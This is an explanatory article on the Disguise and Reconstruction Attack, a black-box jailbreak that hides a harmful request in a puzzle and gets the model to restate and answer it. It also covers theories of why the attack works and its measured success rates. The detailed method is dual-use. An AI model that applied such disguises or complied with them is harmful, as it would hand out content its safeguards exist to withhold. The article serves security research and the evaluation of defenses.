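# The Disguise and Reconstruction Attack (DRA) on language models

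## What the attack is and what its authors released

The Disguise and Reconstruction Attack (DRA) is a method for making a large language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker hides the request inside a harmless-looking prompt, which also gets the model to work out the hidden request, write it in its own answer and continue from there. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Making Them Ask and Answer* and reported a 91.1% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot. *DrAttack* (2024), a separate attack with a confusingly similar name, splits a request into smaller prompts and uses a benign worked example to get the model to reassemble them.

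### Jailbreaks and safety training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write x for the text the model receives, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of its answer. The probability of the whole answer y is then a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on both what the user wrote and what the model has already written. The opening words of an answer therefore help determine the rest, so an attacker has good reason to care how the answer begins.

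In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, which does not specifically stop it from continuing a harmful passage. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers, so a harmful request is paired with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to score answers as human raters would, then adjust the first model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a scoring model. Developers can also add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the training, so an attack may get past one without getting past the other.

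A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks before DRA relied on role play, casting the model as a character in a scenario where the usual rules did not seem to apply. Liu and colleagues describe these as easy to read but not very effective. Other attackers put both the request and the answer into a cipher, which helps to get past the safeguards but makes the output hard to read. Liu and colleagues also warn that when software acts on what a model writes, a jailbreak could let an outsider run code on the machine that hosts the software.

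### Query and completion

A language model receives a chat as one long string of text. Software arranges the conversation in a template, which usually begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's part (the query), a special marker, and the model's part (the completion). As far as Liu and colleagues know, every open-source chat model uses such markers, and training on text in this format teaches a model to tell the query from the completion.

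Liu and colleagues believe that safety fine-tuning leaves a model less guarded against harmful text in its completion than in the query. If they are right, an attacker would want the forbidden request to appear in the completion.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can do this just by typing the request after the marker. A customer of a commercial chatbot normally can't, because the provider's software controls the template and puts whatever the customer types in the query. Liu and colleagues designed their attack for this harder case. The attacker can't see the model's architecture, parameters, training data or output probabilities, and can only send text, read the reply and revise the next attempt. Security researchers call this a black-box attack. GCG, one of the older attacks that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, is a white-box method. It needs the model's gradients,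 the internal quantities that training uses to adjust a network, so it can't run directly against a closed model like GPT-4.

In the black-box setting, only the model can write the completion, so the attacker has to get the model to write out the forbidden request. The paper's title, *Making Them Ask and Answer*, refers to this.

### Hiding the request and restoring it

DRA has three parts: disguise, reconstruction and context manipulation.

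Disguise deals with the obvious obstacle. A well-trained model refuses a harmful request that it meets in plain words in the query, so the plain words have to go. Liu and colleagues took their inspiration from the acrostic, a text in which the first letters of the lines spell out a message. Here is one that hides the phrase "make tea":

> Mountains fade at dusk  
> Apples ripen slowly  
> Kites need wind  
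> Every door stands open  
> Trains run late  
> Even owls sleep  
> All lamps burn low

A filter that searched these lines for the word "tea" would find nothing, and a person skimming them would see only a poem. Anyone who knows to read down the first letters recovers the phrase at once. DRA's puzzles are more elaborate, but they also contain all the information without showing it on the surface.

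In the reconstruction step, DRA has the model recover the disguised request and write it in the completion. Similarly, a reader who solves the acrostic might write "The hidden phrase is 'make tea'" on a fresh sheet, putting the phrase in plain words in text the reader produced. The model needs the restored request to answer it, and according to the paper, safety training protects the model less when the request appears in the completion.

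The first two parts conflict, because a light disguise leaves enough of the request visible for the model to refuse, while a heavy one may keep the model from solving the puzzle, so that it answers some other question or none. After each attempt, the attack therefore checks whether the model complied and whether the request it restated matches the original, since a fluent answer to the wrong question could otherwise count as a success.

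Context manipulation keeps the model on the task of restating the request and surrounds the restated request with language that favors compliance over refusal. Liu and colleagues compare it to building with LEGO, because any wording that serves those purposes will do. Blocking one particular phrasing therefore gives a provider little protection.

### The comparison with shellcode

Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea for disguise and reconstruction from shellcode attacks, an older area of computer security. Shellcode is a small piece of malicious code that an attacker inserts into a running program. Security software looks for known patterns of such code, so attackers scramble it. The scrambled code passes the detector, reaches memory where the computer can execute it, and recovers its original function as it runs.

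In DRA, the forbidden request corresponds to the malicious code, and Liu and colleagues call it the payload. The disguised prompt corresponds to the scrambled version of that code, and the completion to the executable memory, which the payload must reach before it can take effect. Context manipulation has no counterpart in the comparison, and the authors do not claim one.

The shellcode analogy is helpful only up to a point, because unscrambling shellcode is mechanical and gives the same result every time, whereas a language model has to solve a puzzle and sometimes gets it wrong. In an early version of the paper, Liu and colleagues attribute about 69% of the failures on GPT-3.5 to faulty reconstruction, against 33% on the more capable GPT-4. DRA's puzzle therefore seems to be easier for stronger models, whereas shellcode is no easier to unscramble on a stronger processor. A shellcode detector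 is also usually separate from the program under attack, while in DRA the same network has to detect the danger and solve the puzzle, at least when the provider hasn't added its own filter.

### Publication and code

Liu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 February 2024 and revised it on 10 June. They published the final version that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Philadelphia, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. Four of the six authors, including Tong Liu and Yingjie Zhang, work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhe Zhao is at the company RealAI, and Yinpeng Dong is at both RealAI and Tsinghua University.

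The public LLM-DRA code repository for *Making Them Ask and Answer* contains the attack code and 120 test questions under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Liu and colleagues started with 100 questions from earlier papers and a competition, found that copyright violations and misinformation were badly underrepresented, and added questions mainly on those subjects. Illegal activities are still the largest category, at 24.2% of the questions, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs are the smallest, at 8.3%.

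In August 2026, two years after the conference, the repository still did not include the analysis code. The section for it had only the words "Will be released soon!" The authors do not specify what this code would contain. If it covers the experiments on why DRA works, then outsiders have had the code to run the attack but not the code to rerun those experiments. That would be an awkward omission, because the paper presents its explanation as a theoretical foundation.

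The repository's authors call DRA a research prototype and say its results vary from run to run. A prompt that fails once against the web version of GPT-4 may work on the next try. They produced their published examples in June 2024 and caution that later versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not reproduce them. They had sent their findings to OpenAI months earlier and note that the company may have strengthened its models in response.

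Liu and colleagues add that the current prompt template suits 7B models poorly. These models have about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The remark is a little surprising, because early in the paper they report high success rates on two models of that size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. But the attack worked nearly as often on both models when they removed the disguise, so those results are weak evidence that a small model can reconstruct a disguised request.

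### Disclosure and the risk of misuse

Liu and colleagues reported DRA to OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI, and to LMSYS and HuggingFaceH4, which made the open models Vicuna and Zephyr. They used email, public issue trackers and the providers' forms for reporting risky content. OpenAI confirmed some of the conversations the researchers shared and flagged them as toxic. The team also tested the attack on a small scale against five Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Moonshot's Kimi. It worked on all five, and the team notified those providers too. One provider, which the paper does not name, acknowledged the finding and paid a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw.

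The preprint may well have become public before the companies were warned about the attack. The early text of the paper promises to inform them "in the near future", and only the revised text reports that this had been done.

It is also unclear how much a warning can accomplish. A software company can often fix a faulty line of code and send the fix to its customers. If Liu and colleagues are right about the cause, however, this flaw comes from how developers fine-tune models in general. OpenAI can retrain or filter a model on its own servers, but Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded.

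The case for publishing working code is the usual one in security research. Other researchers can check the claims, and defenders can test their systems against the real attack instead of guessing at it from a description. The field has since moved in this direction. For the 2025 symposium, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced a policy that authors should make research results available to the public or explain why they cannot, along with new ethics guidelines.

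Much of the case against the release comes from the paper itself. Liu and colleagues list DRA's low cost as one of their contributions. The attack needs few attempts and no second language model to rewrite the prompts, which they say significantly reduces an adversary's costs. In the repository, they encourage readers to improve the templates or write their own, and they plan future work on making the harmful output harder for filters to catch. A notice limits the code to education and research, but no one can enforce it.

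The release seems defensible, but only narrowly. The published prompts were likely to become less effective as providers updated their commercial chatbots, and the authors warned of this. The lasting risk comes from open models that nobody will retrain, but attackers can already use more direct methods on those, including writing text straight into the model's completion. The case for the release would be stronger with evidence that defenders used the code.

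### DRA as a test for defenders

DRA is now one of the tests in garak, a free, open-source program that checks language models and the applications around them for weaknesses. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a system fail. Detectors then check each response for that failure. By default, garak collects five responses per prompt, which is sensible for an attack as variable as DRA.

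garak's DRA probe cites Liu and colleagues' paper and runs by default. The maintainers place it in Tier 1, their category for probes where a poor result may be a real problem. They advise anyone who gets a poor result to examine the responses, flag them to the security or alignment team and consider adding the result to the model card, which describes a model's properties and limits.

garak's maintainers rank tests like this one highly because an attacker who can dictate what a model writes has a convenient way into the system around it, provided that system has other weaknesses. They do not count rude or offensive output as a security failure. Tier 1 results count twice as much as Tier 2 results in the tool's single summary score. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on that score in place of the full results is a security risk, "without exceptions".

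## Why it works: the authors' explanation and its rivals

Liu and colleagues attribute DRA's success to what they call a positional bias, meaning that models guard less against harmful content in their completions than in prompts. The bias seems real, at least in the open models they tested. Their explanation of its origin is less certain, and two rival explanations account for much of the same evidence.

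### The positional bias argument

The argument starts from the chat markers that separate query from completion. A model learns to tell the two apart, so the same sentence can lead to different answers depending on which side of the marker it falls. What the model learns about harmful text in queries may therefore not carry over to completions.

Fine-tuning then shows the model many refusals that follow a harmful query but very few that follow harmful text in the completion. In supervised fine-tuning, the harmful request is in the query and the completion is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own completions, but training starts from a model that already tends to avoid harmful ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model never properly learns to refuse once its own answer contains harmful text.

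They define the resulting vulnerability with two inequalities:

π(y = d | x) > π(y = d | x′) for every d in D_declination

π(y = d | x) < π(y = d | x′) for every d in D_cooperation

As before, π is the probability of an answer y, and d is one particular answer. The context x has the harmful text in the query, and x′ has the same text in the completion. D_declination is the set of answers that decline the request, and D_cooperation is the set that help with it. In words, moving the harmful text from the query to the completion makes every refusal less likely and every helpful answer more likely.

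The argument about training data supports the claim about refusals better than the claim about cooperation. If harmful text rarely appears in completions during fine-tuning, there will be few examples of refusing it there, but also few of cooperating with it. Liu and colleagues assume that cooperative examples are more common when the harmful text is in the completion, but they give little reason to think so. It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that fine-tuning changes little about how a pretrained model behaves after harmful text in a completion.

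Direct preference optimization also doesn't fit the explanation well, because the worse answer in each training pair may well be harmful. This training does expose the model to harmful completions, but it teaches the model to avoid writing them and gives it no practice at recovering from one it has begun.

### Indirect evidence from Llama-2

Liu and colleagues had no access to the models' fine-tuning data, so they could not count how often harmful requests appear in its completions. Instead, they looked for indirect evidence in a fine-tuned model, Llama-2-13B-Chat.

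One sign was attention, a measure of how heavily a model weighs each earlier token as it processes a later one. Liu and colleagues calculated the share of attention that went to a harmful request as the model processed a fixed refusal. It was 0.029 with the request in the query and 0.108 with the request in the completion. For a fixed cooperative answer, the shares were 0.043 and 0.106. So the model does treat the two positions differently, as the argument requires, but attention rose for both answers, and it rose more for the refusal. This gives no reason to expect weaker safeguards in completions. If anything, giving a harmful request more weight should help the model detect it.

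Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. Most of their 120 harmful requests had higher perplexity in the completion than in the query, which they took as a sign that such requests were rare in the completions the model was trained on. That is probably true, but harmless requests are probably rare there too, since an assistant would seldom write a user's question such as "How do I make tea?" They report no comparison with harmless requests, so the higher perplexity could reflect either a gap in safety training or the ordinary difference between what users and assistants write.

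Their most direct test of the formula used the perplexity of the answers. For an answer d with m tokens,

log PPL(d | x) = −(1/m) × log π(y = d | x),

so a less likely answer has a higher perplexity. When they moved the bare request into the completion, the refusal became less likely in every case. The cooperative answer became more likely in only about half of the cases. More cases fitted the formula when they put encouraging words in front of the request.

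The formula fails this test if taken literally, because it covers every cooperative answer. The modest claim does better. The model had become somewhat less inclined to refuse but not reliably inclined to help, so the attacker still needed encouraging words to get it to help.

### Moving the text and removing the parts

To test whether position affects real attacks, Liu and colleagues took DRA prompts for five open models and added to each the start of the answer they wanted, including the harmful request in plain words. They placed this text either at the start of the completion or at the end of the query. In a separate ablation study, they removed one part of DRA at a time. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) from both experiments.

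| Condition | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Mistral | Zephyr | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 15.8% | 0% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Full DRA | 100% | 69.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| DRA with added text in completion | 100% | 75.8% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| DRA with added text in query | 90.8% | 9.2% | 56.7% | 71.6% | 64.1% |
| DRA without disguise | 82.5% | 0% | 81.7% | 84.1% | 24.2% |
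| DRA without reconstruction | 52.2% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| DRA without context manipulation | 30.8% | 5.8% | 17.5% | 85.0% | 28.3% |

The attack worked better when the added text was in the completion than when the same text was in the query. Its success rate on Llama-2 was 75.8% with the text in the completion and 9.2% with it in the query. On Mixtral the figures were 93.3% and 64.1%. All five models showed this difference, although their developers had used different fine-tuning methods. The gap was smallest on Vicuna, which has little safety training and so has few defenses to weaken.

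Unbalanced data may not be the cause of the gap. Text in the completion is also closer to the reply, and models are known to use position as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models learning to distinguish developer instructions from user input relied partly on how close the text was to the beginning. But distance probably explains little here, because the added text moved only by the length of the marker.

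A more serious problem is that the added text included the start of a compliant answer and could break off mid-sentence. When this text was in the completion, the model only had to continue it, but when it was in the query, the model began a new answer and could open with a refusal. A model's tendency to finish what it has started could produce this gap, whatever the balance of its safety data.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the models with higher success rates in the completion condition were more vulnerable to ordinary DRA. This correlation is weak evidence because it is based on five models and both conditions used the same attack prompts.

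A cleaner test would put the request in the completion without the start of a compliant answer. The ablation comes closest. On Llama-2, DRA's success rate fell from 69.2% to 0% without disguise, to 9.2% without reconstruction and to 5.8% without context manipulation, so the attack depends on all three parts on that model.

In the version without reconstruction, the model still repeated the encouraging words, but a vague phrase replaced the harmful request. Positional bias seems to explain why this version succeeded less often, since the completion contained no harmful request and the attack had less of that bias to exploit. But Liu and colleagues say that the failures often came from the model misunderstanding the task, not from outright refusals. If so, reconstruction helps largely by telling the model what to answer, and the drop in success without it is poor evidence about safety training.

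The result without context manipulation is harder for Liu and colleagues to explain. The prompt still had the model restate the request in its completion, but with much less encouragement, and success on Llama-2 almost vanished. They attribute the drop to direct refusals. They could reply that a model which refuses at once never restates the request, so the bias cannot take effect. To settle this, they would need to report how many refusals came before the restatement and how many came after.

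### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

An older account explains DRA without giving the completion a special role. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

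DRA fits this account well. The disguise exploits mismatched generalization, since a model that can solve a word puzzle may never have been trained to refuse one. Context manipulation exploits competing objectives, because the model follows an instruction about how to begin its response, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Reconstruction connects the two by turning the puzzle into a task the model can carry out.

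Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. On GPT-4, telling the model to open with an enthusiastic phrase worked on 22% of the prompts. Asking for a plain greeting instead worked on 6%, and the unmodified request worked on 3%. Putting both request and answer into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, worked on 34%. Combining the enthusiastic opening, the encoding and a ban on typical refusal wording worked on 56%, and their most elaborate combination worked on 94%. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, much as weaker models fail at DRA's puzzles.

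One of these results fits poorly with positional bias. When GPT-4 received an encoded request but could answer in plain text, the attack succeeded only 9% of the time, against 34% when both the request and the answer were encoded. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the answer a model has already generated influences whether it refuses. Harmful text in a completion therefore triggered some refusals, at least in the 2023 version of GPT-4. This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, who claim only that models guard against harmful text less in the completion than in the query. But it does suggest that having the model restate a request in plain words raises the risk of refusal.

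The best evidence for mismatched generalization in DRA itself comes from five of its six authors. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt to separate harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them. The classifiers were nearly perfect on plain requests, but their accuracy fell to around 80% when DRA had disguised both the harmful requests and the harmless ones. The model had not yet begun its answer at that point, so a bias about completions cannot explain the drop. Still, 80% is well above chance, so much of the information about whether a request was harmful was available, and the model failed to act on it.

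This account is weak because it is so broad that almost any disguised request that works can count as mismatched generalization after the fact. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude either, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines their hypotheses according to the domains of language that training covers, but still describes the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

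*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can resist one at a time, provide evidence for mismatched generalization. DRA's ablation on Llama-2 shows a similar pattern. But a combination can succeed for several reasons, possibly including a positional bias.

### Safety training that stops after the opening words

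Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. To see how this can happen, split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the remainder:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(remainder | x, h₁)

Training can push the whole product towards zero just by making h₁ very unlikely, even if the probability of the remainder, given h₁, stays close to 1. Such a model looks safe, but it is likely to produce the remainder if something gets it past the first token.

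Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of their 330 harmful requests. Forcing the base model, which has no safety training, to open with a stock apology cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead forced the chat model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced a harmful result 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

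On this view, DRA works because the restated request and the promise to help take up the start of the completion, where a refusal would normally come. This also explains the placement experiment, in which only text in the completion prevented the model from starting its answer from scratch.

Qi and colleagues also attribute the weakness to missing training examples, since people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. Training also doesn't penalize a model that always refuses at once for being unable to refuse later. The two accounts differ on whether the important boundary is the marker between query and completion or the end of the answer's opening words. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that turn from harm to refusal, the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. This is good evidence that missing examples contribute to the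 weakness, whichever boundary matters.

Later papers try to explain why safety training stays so shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of what follows. The later tokens therefore provide little training signal, and training mostly changes the model's predictions of the early ones. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token, but the probabilities they measured settled at around 0.5, which they treat as a weaker version of the same effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise argues that the training signal concentrates on early tokens whatever fine-tuning method developers use. If so, the balance of the data is only part of the cause.

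Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage could turn the rest of an answer harmful even after many tokens of refusal, so the first few tokens can't be the only weak point. DRA would then depend on the model continuing from harmful text, wherever in the answer that text appears. The effect of safety training doesn't have to be concentrated at the start either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a training method that moves most of it to a stretch of assessment before an explicit decision.

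### Where the predictions differ

All of these accounts predict that DRA can work, so its success doesn't show which is right. They differ more on which defenses should work. If positional bias is the main cause, training on refusals that follow harmful text in completions should make DRA much less effective, even if none of the examples contains a puzzle. Qi and colleagues would expect something similar, provided the examples reach far enough into the answer. If Wei and colleagues are right, disguised requests should keep working until safety training covers disguises too.

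Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, came close to running this test because they built their own safety data. They start from "refusal position bias", their term for the tendency of refusals in training data to come at the very start of a response. Trained models also tend to refuse at the start. Across 800 attack queries, Llama-3-70B-Instruct refused 441 times within the first five tokens and twice after that.

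They then trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on examples in which a refusal follows part of a harmful answer. The success rate of an attack that presents the request as text to be continued fell from 95% to 25%. But the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task so that it emerges as the model writes, went from 86% to 88%.

CodeAttack isn't DRA, but it also makes a hidden request appear in the completion. If missing examples of that kind were the main problem, the new data should have helped. The result favors mismatched generalization, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to inputs unlike the training data. But the result isn't decisive, because CodeAttack's success rate fell to 28% when they instead trained the model to refuse at every position in a harmful answer. The earlier examples may have given the model too little practice.

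The DRA researchers have also changed their position. In 2024 they blamed biases that fine-tuning introduces. A year later, Zhang and colleagues argued that models' failure to recognize harm partway through an answer comes from pretraining, and faulted standard fine-tuning for not correcting it. They still suspect a scarcity of suitable examples. But they also found that from the second to the eighth token of a harmful answer, the text was about as predictable to the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as to its pretrained counterpart. This fits the modest version of positional bias, where fine-tuning leaves an old weakness in place, better than the version where fine-tuning creates a new one.

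## How often it succeeds and how many queries it needs

In the original tests, DRA got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about nine in ten harmful questions, and successful attacks took fewer than four queries on average. Later researchers measured much lower success rates. Much of the difference comes from how each team defines success, though some newer models also resist the attack better.

### The original results

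Liu and colleagues tested DRA on their set of 120 questions, most of them reworded to begin with a word like "how" or "what". To count as successful, an attack had to produce an answer that contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list from the GCG paper and, as a check on relevance, more than half of the words in the question. A classifier built for HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, also had to label the answer harmful. Without DRA, GPT-3.5 answered one of the questions and GPT-4 answered none.

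Liu and colleagues ran three other attacks on the same questions with the same judge. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, GPTfuzzer mutates jailbreak prompts written by people, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives each attack's success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack. The researchers tested GPT-4 both through its API, the interface for software developers, and on the web.

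| Model | DRA | GPTfuzzer | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100%, 2.30 | 95.0%, 4.81 | 95.8%, 12.41 | 96.7%, ≈7,100 |
| Llama-2 | 69.2%, 4.18 | 60.8%, 120.12 | 2.5%, 9.33 | 49.2%, ≈32,000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.3%, 2.44 | 68.3%, 23.15 | 62.5%, 17.54 | – |
| GPT-4 API | 89.2%, 2.38 | 59.2%, 22.90 | 63.3%, 19.65 | – |
| GPT-4 web | 91.1%, 3.80 | – | – | – |

DRA's lead is clearest on the GPT models. Through the GPT-4 API, it succeeded on 107 questions, compared with 76 for PAIR, and used about an eighth as many queries per success. On Llama-2, which ran with an unusually strict system prompt, DRA beat GPTfuzzer by only ten questions. That difference could be due to chance, but GPTfuzzer needed almost thirty times as many queries.

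The comparison with GCG is less fair. Liu and colleagues point out that GCG could add only 20 tokens to a request, while the black-box attacks could surround it with far more text. An attacker who runs GCG on their own copy of a model also has less reason to limit queries.

To test how much the disguise matters, the researchers replaced it with five others and left the rest of DRA unchanged. On GPT-3.5, translating the request into Swahili worked 80.8% of the time and rewriting it as persuasion worked 72.5%, so the rest of the prompt evidently contributes a lot to the attack's success on that model. On Llama-2, persuasion was the best substitute at 36.7%, about half of DRA's usual rate. A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, almost never worked on either model. GPT-3.5 mostly misread such character-level codes, and Llama-2 mostly refused the cipher.

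### Problems with the original figures

The 91.1% success rate in the paper's abstract cannot be a share of 120 questions, because 109 successes would give 90.8% and 110 would give 91.7%. Every other success rate in the table matches a whole number out of 120. The team ran the web test behind this figure by hand, so they may have used fewer questions. For example, 41 successes out of 45 would give 91.1%. But the paper states no separate sample size for this test, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. The API result, 107 out of 120, is a better basis for claims about GPT-4.

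The query averages are also lower than an attacker's real costs, because they cover only successful attacks. On Llama-2, DRA's 83 successes at 4.18 queries each come to about 347 queries. The paper does not give the limit at which the attack stops trying. Suppose that each of the 37 failures used 20 queries, an assumption taken from the example setting in the code repository. Then the cost per success is

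(83 × 4.18 + 37 × 20) / 83 ≈ 1,087 / 83 ≈ 13 queries,

or about three times the published average. On the GPT-4 API, the same assumption gives about five queries per success, twice the published average.

This correction improves DRA's standing against PAIR. PAIR's average of 9.33 queries on Llama-2 is based on only three successes. If its 117 failures took 20 queries each, PAIR used almost 800 queries per success.

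There is a smaller discrepancy on Vicuna, where the table gives 2.30 queries and the text gives 1.30 iterations. Perhaps the text leaves out the first attempt, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues describe their success rates as a lower bound because, when they checked answers by hand, they found some successful attacks that their judge, the HarmBench classifier, had rejected. But when they used GPT-4 as the judge instead, the rate fell from 69.2% to 64.2% on Llama-2, from 93.3% to 90.8% on GPT-3.5, and from 89.2% to 86.7% on the GPT-4 API. The rates for Vicuna and the web version of GPT-4 stayed the same. Liu and colleagues prefer the original figures because HarmBench's developers found that the classifier agreed with human judgments more often than GPT-4 did. The classifier may be the better judge, but if it also accepts some failed attacks, the rates are not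 a lower bound.

### Answers that only restate the question

The original judge's relevance test also does little to screen out DRA's failures. The attack gets the model to restate the request, so an answer can contain most of the question's words even if nothing useful follows. PAIR's answers may be less likely to pass, because PAIR rewords the request as it goes.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, tried to measure how much useful content an answer contains. They wrote a list of scoring points for each of 200 harmful questions, with an average of 4.3 points per question. For a harmless question like "How do I make tea?", the list might include naming a type of tea, heating the water, steeping the leaves and taking them out. An answer that covered two of those four points would score 50%. Their success rate for N questions is the average of these scores:

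ASR = (1/N) × Σ (points covered in answer i / points listed for question i)

A result of 25% could mean that a quarter of the answers were complete, or that every answer was a quarter complete. Liu and colleagues instead scored each answer as either a success or a failure.

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on up to five models each, and the best had an average score of only about 30%. DRA averaged 12.4% on the 180 core questions, third among the six black-box attacks, behind GPTfuzzer at 19.7% and PAIR at 13.8%. DRA's scores ranged from zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27.8% on GPT-4 Turbo, and they varied more relative to their average than any other attack's.

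On Llama-2, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of 13.9% for PAIR and 2.5% for DRA, the reverse of the original ranking. However, they used the 7B version, and DRA's prompt template is poorly suited to models of that size.

Huang and colleagues think that earlier evaluations overrated DRA because its answers focus on reconstructing the question instead of providing harmful content. They also measured how often different judges wrongly accept an answer that only repeats or rephrases the question. A check for refusal phrases accepted 87.6% of such answers, a language model following HarmBench's instructions accepted 63.6%, and their own method accepted 5.2%. An answer that only restates the question could therefore pass all three of the original tests.

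This objection is serious, but it does not establish how many of DRA's original successes were empty. The error rates cover answers from all ten attacks. Huang and colleagues also ran HarmBench's instructions on a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, whereas Liu and colleagues used HarmBench's specially trained classifier. Huang and colleagues were also comparing their own method with rival methods, on failures that another language model had selected.

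They also scored DRA's answers with four judges. The average was about 13% with their own scoring points, 25.6% with PAIR's judge, 39.5% with StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, and 47.1% with HarmBench's instructions. The choice of judge therefore affects the result a lot, but even the highest average is far below the original 90% or so on the GPT models. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the questions or the way each team ran the attack.

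Giving partial credit for specific content is more informative for judging how much an attacker would learn. A yes-or-no judge is reasonable for testing whether safety training makes a model refuse, since a response that offers help but contains a useless plan is still not a refusal.

### Newer models and nineteen judges

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, tested DRA on 14 models with 342 harmful prompts. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Huang and colleagues, all as percentages.

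| Model | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27.8% | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 13% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 54% |
| GPT-5 | – | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | – | 78% |

By this measure, DRA still worked more than half the time on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out over a year after the attack became public. It worked much less often on GPT-5. DRA was the most successful of 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B but the second least successful of 15 on GPT-5.

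GPT-5 resisted some attacks better than others, and Cipher, which encodes the request, succeeded 61% of the time. DRA's low score on GPT-5 could mean that OpenAI had fixed the weakness DRA exploits, but a filter may have stopped the attack instead. Chen and colleagues found that some attacks on closed models triggered the provider's content moderation. If that happened here, the low score is weak evidence about the model's safety training.

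Chen and colleagues also had 19 judges score the attacks on Vicuna-7B. DRA's success rate was between 66% and 99% according to 17 of them. It was 2% according to ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that scored nearly every attack close to zero, and 27% according to RADAR, the team's own system, in which several AI agents debate the verdict.

DRA's average score across the 19 judges is 78%, exactly its score on Vicuna-7B in the main results. The averages for the other 18 attacks also match their main results, so the Vicuna scores are almost certainly averages over the judges. The paper doesn't say whether the scores for the other models are too. If they are, the two harsh judges probably lower them all somewhat. Without those two, DRA's score on Vicuna-7B would be 85%.

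### Why the scores disagree

Both teams tested DRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results were 5.4% and 61%. Partial credit must explain some of this difference. The questions also differed, although Chen and colleagues drew some of theirs from GuidedBench. Neither result is directly comparable with the original 69.2% on Llama-2, an older and larger model tested with different questions and a different judge. Liu and colleagues used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Huang and colleagues used versions from 2024.

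The success rate also depends on the number of tries. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent models plain harmful requests without any jailbreak and counted a request as successful if at least one try worked. Going from five tries to eighty raised the success rate from 58% to 98% on Vicuna and from 46% to 67% on GPT-3.5, but only from 4% to 9% on Llama-2. Repeated tries alone can therefore produce a high success rate on a poorly guarded model, but they have much less effect on a well-guarded one.

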